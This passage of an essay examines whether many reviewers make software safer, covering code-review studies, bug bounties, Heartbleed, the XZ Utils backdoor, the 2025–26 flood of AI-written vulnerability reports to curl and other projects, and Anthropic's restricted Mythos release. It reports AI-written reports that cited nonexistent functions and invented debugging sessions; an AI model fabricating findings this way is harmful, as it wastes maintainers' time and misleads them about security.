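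People probably ask for more reviewers when they think code is difficult or dangerous, so the first finding is weaker evidence against Linus's law than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hard file starts with 10 vulnerabilities and five reviewers catch 80% of them. An easy file starts with one, and its single reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it. On average, two vulnerabilities remain in the hard file and 0.7 in the easy one, even though the hard file's reviewers caught a much larger share. Adjusting for file size doesn't remove the problem, because a short piece of code that handles passwords can be more dangerous than a long one that draws menus.

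To measure whether an extra reviewer helps, researchers would need to know how many vulnerabilities the code had before the review. They could plant some and assign reviewers at random. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) comes closer to this than the earlier studies because every review it compares had a vulnerability to find. It compares reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, an operating system related to the Chromium browser.

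Reviewers were less likely to spot a vulnerability when the change involved more files or directories, and more likely to spot one when the change was meant to fix a bug. Developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss vulnerabilities, perhaps because they get the hardest changes or because they hurry. This doesn't contradict the 2014 finding, which concerned experience with vulnerabilities in particular, because a developer can review many changes without gaining that experience.

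If that is right, a large public helps when some of its members know what to look for and review the code in manageable pieces. The number of people who could have read the code matters much less.

### Open and closed programs compared

Advocates of openness can fairly object to studies that count known flaws, because the count may reflect how many people are looking for them.

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) includes data on Firefox 2, which is open source, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7, which isn't. Both browsers came out in the same week of October 2006. By the end of January 2009, people had published 167 vulnerabilities in Firefox and 74 in Internet Explorer. Internet Explorer was safer by that count, but 49 of its vulnerabilities still had no patch, compared with 34 of Firefox's.

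If a long list of reported flaws is treated as evidence of scrutiny and a short one as evidence of good code, no list could count against openness. Better evidence would be how severe the flaws were, how long they had been in the code and whether anyone fixed them.

Schryen studied vulnerabilities and patches in 17 widely used software packages, eight open-source and nine closed-source, including operating systems, web servers, databases and office software. He took the vulnerabilities from a US government database and searched by hand for patches on vendors' sites and in other records.

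| Measure (median across packages) | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities rated highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share still without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

Open source comes out ahead on every line, but the differences in severity could be due to chance. If the two groups were alike, Schryen's tests gave probabilities of 0.11 and 0.06 for differences at least that large, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. He concluded that open and closed software don't differ significantly. But with only 17 packages, only a large difference would be statistically significant, so it is safer to treat the question as open than to conclude that the two were equally secure.

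Patching seemed to depend more on the vendor than on the type of software. Microsoft left only 4% of the known vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched, but about two-thirds of those in Internet Explorer 7 and its Outlook Express email program. No open-source package had such a high share unpatched, and Schryen suggests open development may prevent extremely poor patching. He saw no difference in how vulnerabilities appeared over time between open projects that take code from any volunteer and those that a small group controls. In 12 of the 17 packages, people published vulnerabilities at a steady rate, which fits Rescorla's view that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was not running out.

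Schryen didn't adjust for each program's size or number of users, which affect how many flaws exist and how hard people look for them. Still, his results suggest that publishing source code alone doesn't make software much safer.

### What another searcher adds

Bug bounties are useful for studying Linus's law because participants are definitely looking for flaws. Maillart and colleagues collected data on the rewards that 35 public programmes had paid up to February 2016 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. They wanted to learn whether a programme gains more from new participants or from more work by existing ones.

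They found that the number of bugs, B, grew slightly faster than the number of participants, h:

B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many participants therefore had about 2.1 times as many bugs to show for it. For each individual, on the other hand, returns fell quickly. The total reward for finding k bugs in one programme rose roughly as k^1.40, because later bugs paid more, but the chance of getting as far as the kth bug fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

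k^1.40 × k^−1.85 = k^−0.45

Maillart and colleagues calculated that, within a single programme, the expected payoff for the tenth bug was about 35% of that for the first. Across all the programmes together, the payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19 for the kth bug. It therefore made sense for participants to find a few bugs in one programme and then move to another.

The falling returns fit Brady and colleagues' prediction that a varied group finds more bugs than a single team. On this view, a company can't replace a crowd by hiring its best members, because the others would have found different bugs. Maillart and colleagues therefore recommend that programmes focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

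Their evidence is weaker on how much a newcomer adds. The data come from rewards, so h probably leaves out people who searched and found nothing. Programmes with many easy bugs may also attract more participants, in which case some of the apparent effect of adding participants would come from the bugs being easy to find. The evidence that each person's returns fall is more convincing, although boredom could cause some of the fall.

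New programmes also seem to draw participants away from existing ones. In the simplest of the researchers' regressions, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Discoveries also declined with time since launch, in proportion to t^−0.4, so a programme was receiving about 40% as many reports ten months after launch as it was one month after. A company that releases a new AI system every few months may get a burst of attention each time, but partly at the expense of its older systems and other companies' systems.

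Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, tested the value of diversity by comparing what employees and outsiders reported in Chromium and Firefox. In Chromium, employees most often found code that read or wrote outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often found code that used memory the program had already released. The two groups also differed in which parts of the browser they reported on and how severe their findings were, with outsiders reporting more of the critical vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence that outsiders do more than repeat a company's own testing.

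It is less clear whether outsiders look for flaws in the same places as attackers. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had used, so they treat their comparison with caution. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited the XPConnect component, where outsiders rarely reported flaws. All the exploited Chromium vulnerabilities affected stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, compared with 79% of those that outsiders reported.

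### How long flaws last and how often people find them twice

Vulnerabilities can stay in popular open-source software for years, which suggests that not every bug is shallow. Kees Cook, a Linux security developer, looked at 556 kernel vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2016 and found that they lasted about five years on average, close to what a colleague had found in 2010. The 34 high-severity ones lasted an average of 6.4 years, longer than the minor ones. On his blog, codeblog (2016), he wrote that developers were getting better at fixing bugs but were also adding more of them. Many devices also ran old kernels that rarely or never received updates, so bugs lasted even longer on them.

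Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long vulnerabilities lasted in 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* The average was four years, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt, the researchers' university, in its announcement *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which covers a different set of projects, reports that half of the vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year. The two results are compatible because a few very old flaws can pull an average far above the typical case.

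Lifetimes can also be misleading. They cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed, not those still hidden, and AI tools have since found flaws that were decades old. In the 11 projects, the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year has been rising, but that can happen even as users become safer. If a project normally fixes two one-year-old flaws a year, and then fixes a ten-year-old one as well, the average rises from one year to four. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (2022) attributes part of the rise to the code getting older. It also reports that vulnerable code survived for less time than other code, a mildly encouraging sign. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs, had not significantly reduced how long memory-related flaws lasted.

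A flaw's lifetime shows how long defenders took, but the danger also depends on whether anyone else would have found the flaw in the meantime. Atefi and colleagues used duplicate reports to estimate how often people rediscover the same flaw. They had 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, going back to 2008, and 6,066 for Firefox, going back to 2012. Both sets end in September 2022, before duplicate reports from people using the same AI tools became a problem. The researchers compared stable releases with development releases, which are used mostly by testers.

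| Release | Outside reporters | Vulnerabilities rediscovered at least once | Average days from first report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.6% | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.3% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.3% | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.4% | 103 |

The Chromium figures offer some support for early release to testers. Stable versions had more than six times as many outside reporters as development versions, and those reporters had more than six times as long to find the same flaw before it was patched. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that testers had already removed many of the easy flaws during development, leaving harder ones. The Firefox figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because people had more time to rediscover flaws in the development versions.

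Many rediscoveries happened within a few days of the first report, after which the rate dropped and stayed low for a long time. There seem to be a few flaws that several people will soon notice and many more that may stay hidden for years.

Duplicate reports are at best a rough guide to what attackers know. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied secret knowledge more directly in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the policy research institute RAND. They used data on more than 200 exploits, or working methods of attack, that their holders had kept private. The exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, someone else found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection.

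These rates look low. On Rescorla's condition, a 9% chance of hostile rediscovery would justify disclosure only if secret exploitation did about ten times as much harm as the attacks that follow a patch. But the browser rates cover only the period before a patch, which is often a few weeks, and without a patch a flaw may stay in the code for years. If the chance of rediscovery stayed at RAND's 5.7% a year, it would reach about 34% after seven years, and disclosure would be justified if secret exploitation did only about twice as much harm. The RAND rate comes from one collection of exploits and leaves out people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so the true figure could be quite different.

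### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. In 2011 a doctoral student in Germany wrote a feature for it called a heartbeat, which lets two computers check that they are still connected. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The new code didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or even the site's secret key, and the attack left no trace in ordinary logs.

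One of OpenSSL's few regular developers reviewed the code, missed the mistake and added the code to OpenSSL on the last day of 2011. It went out to users in March 2012. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, reported the flaw to OpenSSL on April 1, 2014. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently at about the same time. The flaw became public on April 7 along with a fix, after the faulty code had been available for anyone to read for more than two years.

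Mehta found the flaw by reading the source code line by line, so openness did eventually help. Codenomicon's engineers found it while improving a testing tool that would also have worked on closed software. The two discoveries came within days of each other, after two years in which nobody had reported the flaw. This timing also fits the clusters in the browser data.

OpenSSL had very few people looking for such mistakes. The foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations and earned most of its income from contract work. Only one person worked on the code full-time. Its users included some of the richest companies in the world, and each could assume that somebody else was checking. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, later said of the large open-source failures of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, about a dozen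 technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects.

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's public code for two years, a short time by OpenSSL's standards, though people often cite it as a refutation of Linus's law. It became famous because of the damage it could do. It refutes the belief that popular code must be well reviewed, which is a weaker claim than Linus's law, but many of OpenSSL's users seem to have relied on it.

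Paying people to find bugs doesn't solve the problem if nobody pays the people who have to handle the reports. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, surveyed and interviewed maintainers, the people in charge of open-source projects. Most had used huntr, a bounty service that has accepted only AI and machine-learning projects since late 2023. Maintainers often have little security training or funding. Those in the study valued hearing about flaws privately, but struggled most with pressure to review reports and with bug hunters who cared more about money or credit than about security.

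### XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils exploited this shortage of help. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to take on another maintainer. Collin replied that his ability to work on the project had been limited, partly by long-term mental health problems. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind these accounts, but they were probably working together.

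Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code directly and then to publish new versions. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, so a volunteer who carefully read the repository would not have seen the whole attack. On some versions of Linux, the backdoor interfered with SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to distant machines. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines.

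Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring the database's performance on a test version of the Debian operating system, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd error messages from a memory-checking tool. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the compromised version's release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

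This story supports both sides of the argument about openness. Freund could investigate because he had the source code and was free to take the system apart, and he caught the backdoor early because people like him use unfinished versions. With a closed product, he might have reported the slow logins and waited. But openness also let a stranger with no verified identity become a maintainer, and no reviewer caught the attack. A study that measured scrutiny by counting the people who edited the code would have counted the attacker, Jia Tan, as added scrutiny.

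Freund was lucky as well as skilled. If the backdoor had run a little faster, he might have had no reason to investigate. Other attacks of this kind may have gone unnoticed because they didn't slow anything down, and those would be missing from any record of how well public scrutiny works.

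## What happened when AI multiplied bug reports

The maintainer of XZ Utils had too little help, but in 2025 and 2026 many other maintainers suddenly had large numbers of people looking for flaws in their code. AI tools that read source code and point out security holes had become cheap and easy to get, so someone who could never have found a vulnerability by hand could now send a long, technical report about one. People used these tools to look for flaws in ordinary software, not in AI systems. The episode gives early evidence on what happens when the number of people looking for flaws jumps, and on whether releasing a capable AI system to the public helps defenders.

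The rise in bug reports is a natural experiment only in a loose sense. AI tools reached every project at about the same time, so there is no similar project without them to compare against. Maintainers also changed their bounties, reporting channels and own tools during the same period. Their records show how many reports arrived and how maintainers judged them. Nobody knows how many of the flaws people would have found without AI, or how many of them attackers had already found and kept secret.

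### From invented reports to too many good ones

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain it, and its developers put the number of copies at perhaps 30 billion. A small team looks after it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the reports they receive.

In 2025 curl received reports at more than twice the rate of earlier years, and many were worthless. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines an AI-written one that cited a nonexistent function, described a crash that didn't happen, and quoted a made-up debugging session. Somebody on the team still had to check it. curl paid for valid reports at the time, so people had a reason to send even bad ones in the hope of a reward. It stopped paying on February 1, 2026, and moved its reports from HackerOne to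 GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub was a poor fit, so in March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop, his word for the worthless reports, was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as in 2024, before the AI reports began. A few weeks later he reported a rate of more than one report a day, four to five times that of 2024. If the share of real vulnerabilities stayed similar, the project was learning of four to five times as many as in 2024. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May, including the first months of 2026.

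It is less clear why the slop disappeared. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and says that maintainers of other projects, including some that don't use HackerOne, saw the same change. Ending the rewards may also have helped. Google kept paying for reports about its open-source software, and received so many invalid ones that it stopped accepting submissions on October 1, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. It will reconsider in early 2027. curl ended its rewards just as the tools were improving, so its record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

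Stenberg has also published the verdicts on two scans by Anthropic's systems. In May someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered only to selected users, ran it on curl's code. In November curl received its first batch of findings from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking open-source projects that sign up.

| What curl's team decided | Ordinary reports in 2026 | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
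|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities claimed | More than one a day by late spring | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15–16% (April) | 1 | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bugs | About 43% | 1 | 36 (80%) |
| Neither | About 40% | 3 | 4 (9%) |

Some reports classed as "neither" describe real behaviour that curl's documentation already covers. This mistake is common, and accounts for three of the five Mythos findings. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged that the November reports were of high quality but far too readily classed flaws as vulnerabilities. In 41 of the 45 cases there was something to fix, though mostly problems that no user had ever run into. One report was wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the security hole it warned about. The 11% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier rate, because curl had meanwhile raised its threshold for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

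Most of what people found was minor, but one flaw was serious. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading files to it. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on October 14, after shortening the release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would have been extremely difficult, but he rated the flaw HIGH, the first curl vulnerability to get that rating since 2023. Fuzzers test curl's code continuously and outside experts have audited it several times, so this is good evidence that AI tools find serious flaws other methods miss. It is weaker evidence for the value of having many people look for flaws, because Tong worked for the company that made the tool.

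Stenberg says in his slides that each report takes hours or days to assess and that better reports take longer, while the fix itself is usually quick. He also quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in staff time.

By the end of spring Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. The curl team then refused all vulnerability reports for July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the team's best decision in a long while. They went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, and no emergency came up. He said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he would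 be surprised if they had. Reports hadn't slowed at other projects where he is on the security team. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

### Overload at other projects

OpenSSL, which had one full-time programmer when Heartbleed became public, had a similar surge. Its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026 that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. In a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, developers from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told him they had noticed the same trend. Developers who had seen a surge were probably more likely to answer.

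Weak reports also drive skilled people away. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, who says companies now take much longer to review genuine findings. He can't see himself continuing to send his best work to programmes that fail to tell him apart from someone with no record. Maillart and colleagues, using data from before these AI tools existed, advised bounty programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers. If each newcomer now submits a lot of unchecked AI output and experienced researchers leave, that advice could make a programme worse.

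Code contributions can be affected too. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four submitted code changes is low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. However, the survey relies on people's impressions and groups bad code with AI-written code that may be good. Stenberg also says that curl's surge is confined to vulnerability reports and hasn't affected ordinary bug reports or code contributions.

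One remedy is for whoever runs the tool to check its findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. The average was 16.5 reports per project, which a small team could work through in weeks. The count doesn't measure how many real flaws the checkers discarded, but most projects could accept missing some in exchange for a queue they can finish. In the earlier triage calculation, too, whether the extra reports helped or hurt users depended on sorting.

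### When everyone finds the same flaw

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He wrote that anyone who found a bug with AI should assume somebody else had found it too, and should send a patch with the report. In April, the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen had already reported that maintainers elsewhere could be sent the same flaw several days in a row.

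The case for having many people look for flaws rested on the variety of their approaches, which AI reduces. A hundred people who give the same model similar instructions search in more similar ways than a hundred people reading code by themselves, so the hundredth person adds less. Some variety remains because researchers use different models and instruct them differently, and Stenberg expects them to keep finding new flaws that way.

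Duplicates also bear on the old argument between Rescorla and Simon over how often two people find the same flaw. Neither Torvalds nor Stenberg gives a rate, but for flaws that common AI tools can find, their accounts suggest a much higher rate than the browser and RAND data did. Attackers can use the same tools. When they are nearly certain to find a flaw too, Rescorla's condition for disclosure holds almost regardless of the harms involved, so staying silent about it protects hardly anyone.

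Long periods of private disclosure also become harder to justify. By convention, a finder gives the maintainer up to 90 days before publishing. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds and discloses the flaw in that time is about 1.4%. If instead a new person found it every month on average (an invented figure), the chance of at least one rediscovery would be 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, within 90 days and still 37% within two weeks.

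Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, told colleagues that embargoes are "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools", because somebody else can publish the same flaw the next day. Such duplicate discoveries are a stronger reason to shorten embargoes than to abolish them. Most attackers still don't know about a flaw that several people have found, so keeping it private for two weeks while the fix is written may be worthwhile.

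curl has adopted a compromise. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public, and it keeps only HIGH and CRITICAL ones private. Over 90% of the submissions of the past few years fell below HIGH. Stenberg admits that attackers will get a slightly longer chance to exploit the minor flaws. In return, he hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. As soon as curl announces a set of fixes, people already point AI tools at them to look for gaps and similar mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release.

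### What restricted access achieved

Anthropic had tried a different approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, mostly makers of important software, so they could repair their systems before the public had anything as capable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the model Claude Opus 4.6.

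Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and keeps a public tally of the results. Openwall (2026), a security site with a widely read mailing list, has a copy of part of the May tally, which can be compared with the latest one.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
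| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws was easier than reporting them. Anthropic (2026) reports that six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws by November and judged 94% of them valid. About 4,100 of the valid ones had not gone to a maintainer. Some were already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. It sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked for this. Maintainers had answered 71% of all its reports.

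"Valid" is also a generous label, because it includes real bugs that a maintainer will probably never fix, for example because they sit in code that hardly anyone can reach. curl's team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities in its Mythos report. curl is a single, heavily tested project, so this doesn't show how often maintainers in general disagree with the security firms, but it is a reason to treat the 94% as an upper limit on the share that maintainers would call vulnerabilities.

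In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches: it was early in the 90-day window, Anthropic had probably missed some fixes in its count, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November the first explanation largely no longer applied to the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, which is very unlikely, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Unrecorded patches could explain part of the gap, but overload probably explains more of it.

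VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, calculated five months into the project that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings. The share is so low because VulnCheck divided by every candidate, including thousands that nobody had checked or reported. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

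Anthropic can't publish the details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it does publish a ledger of digital fingerprints, each computed from the full description of one flaw. When it later releases a description, anyone can check it against the fingerprint. This makes it hard to alter a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding was important. The tally also doesn't record how long each flaw had been in the code, so nobody can use it to test whether Mythos finds flaws older than the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

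OpenAI's programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, are harder to judge. Infosecurity Magazine links them to the same surge in genuine findings but gives no figures for flaws found or fixed. Athena, a coalition run by the software company Chainguard, pools flaws that its members find through Glasswing, Daybreak and similar access, so its total mixes the two companies' results. It said in July that it had processed more than 40,000 flaws, but not how many had a fix.

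Organisations that repair their own code patched far more flaws, in less time, than projects that depend on volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for its business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable than Mythos but which anybody could buy. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty and severity, and a company can choose which of its own flaws to fix. Still, the size of the gap suggests that having staff to make repairs mattered more than having the strongest model.

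### Should companies delay public release?

Opponents of delay point out that most defenders aren't partners of an AI company. Anthropic had promised open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg, whose software runs on billions of devices, signed the contract and waited for weeks, and in the end someone else ran the scan for him. Companies also don't decide alone who gets access. Leicht writes that Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Glasswing but was stopped, which he counts among the US government's first moves to control advanced AI.

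The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* makes a broader case for release, mainly because a wide gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can use concentrates power and leaves society less time to understand what is coming. It argues that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefit, because a full release lets a wider range of defenders prepare and shows more people what the systems can do. The essay describes Mythos as too weak to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. It recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and its own internal use.

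*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, expect little from limiting the best security models to trusted users, because general-purpose models keep getting stronger. curl's experience partly supports them. Before the Mythos scan, its developers had used three other AI products, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and about twenty bugs. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", but noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

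The argument for delay is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos. If someone released one without such safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software at low cost. The essay against delay says that delay is probably good for preventing misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over a few years, and is likely to do harm in the long run. It also says that keeping defenders permanently ahead might even be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse, but that this would take discipline, be very expensive, and be dangerous if a large jump in public capability came later.

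Firefox is the best evidence that restricting a model's release can give defenders a head start. Mozilla had staff who could act on what they found, and the restricted model seems to have found about ten times as many flaws as its publicly available predecessor. The two models were tested on different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but extra effort alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

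Mozilla could also finish its repairs in time, which is a condition for a head start to work in Commey's model. Most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list could not, and a longer delay would do little for them unless somebody used the time to pay for repairs. Immediate release wouldn't have solved their problem either, because it would have added more reports to the same queue. The timing of release matters less to these projects than who checks the findings and writes the fixes.

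Some companies have begun to pay for that work, which affects who gets protection first. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, which repairs open-source components for businesses. Chainguard privately patches the flaws in Athena's pool and gives members the corrected versions before it tells the public. Both projects plan to pass their fixes back to the original maintainers. Until they do, a bank in the coalition may be running a safe copy of a program while a school runs the vulnerable one. IBM offers one part of Lightwell free to universities and charities, which narrows the gap somewhat.

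### Fixed, but not in the version people use

Anthropic describes its patched flaws as ones for which maintainers have released fixes, but under the glossary in its *About this dashboard*, a patch need only have "landed". In open-source projects, that usually means a developer has added it to the main branch, the copy of the code where developers work on the next version. Someone then has to copy the change into each older version the project still supports.

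Maintainers sometimes fix a security flaw in a project's main branch but leave the fix out of the latest release. In the podcast interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, who works for the security software company Orca Security, says his automated search has found thousands of these missing fixes. That number needs independent checking. Copying fixes into a release is manual work, and small teams tend to put features first. The developers generally knew that they were fixing a vulnerability, and their notes on the change often named the related security advisory. Openness helps attackers here, because they can read those notes, study the fix and use the flaw against everyone running the official release.

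Even a proper release can take a long time to reach users. Many applications contain dozens of open-source components, and each one needs its own patch and new release, in sequence, according to a publication from the Association for Computing Machinery. Staff at a large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library on their Windows computers. He couldn't, because another application had installed it, and only whoever built that copy could replace it safely.

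New users also keep downloading old versions. In early 2026 Stenberg looked through nuget, a Microsoft service from which programmers download ready-made components, and found at least seven badly outdated copies of curl. The most popular dated from November 2016 and had 64 known vulnerabilities. People were still downloading it almost 1,000 times a week. He reported it, and Microsoft replied that updating a package was up to the person who had uploaded it.

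## Organised public tests of AI systems

Some companies and conferences have invited outsiders to look for flaws in AI systems themselves, under set rules and usually for prizes. The outsiders' findings are harder to judge than a report of a flaw in curl, because a programmer can usually check whether a program reads memory it shouldn't, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. However, the organisers know roughly how many people took part and what they were trying to do, which is seldom clear with ordinary use.

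### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2018 Twitter began cropping pictures in users' feeds with an algorithm trained on records of where people's eyes go first. In September 2020 users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers investigated for four months and found that it did, and that it also favoured women over men. In May 2021 the company began showing photos of standard shapes uncropped on phones.

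Then, for a week from July 30, 2021, Twitter invited the public to examine the algorithm's code and submit evidence of other biases. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), eight entries had arrived by the last evening and about 32 by the next morning, and a small team had less than 48 hours to grade them. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the algorithm preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely featured people with white hair or people in wheelchairs, and that it favoured English text over Arabic in memes.

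This is fairly good evidence that a public test adds something, because a competent team had already spent months on the same system. Twitter's researchers had looked only at gender and at race, which they reduced to Black and white, while the outsiders also thought of age, disability and language. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, quotes Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team as saying that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". Nobody can check that estimate, and Clarke's employer was hosting the contest. Twitter's team might have caught several of the biases itself if it had started with a longer list of groups, so the outsiders may have contributed mainly by thinking of more groups to test.

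Few repairs followed directly, because Twitter was already phasing the algorithm out. Twitter said in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that it would use the contest's scoring system in its own risk assessments. It also suggested that the model had learned its biases from openly available eye-tracking data, which other companies may have used too, though they were free to ignore the findings.

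The five prizes totalled $7,000, half of it for the winner, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Kayser-Bril put that at about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, and noted that about 25 other entrants got nothing. He argues that companies pay far more for security holes because security helps to sell products and the law makes firms disclose breaches. People harmed by biased algorithms are often not paying customers, so he expects bias bounties to stay small unless regulators apply some pressure.

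Entries earned more points if the bias they found affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discourages people from studying harms to small groups, such as trans people. A company's own testers are probably most likely to overlook such groups, so the rule worked against one of the main reasons for asking the public to test.

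### DEF CON 2023

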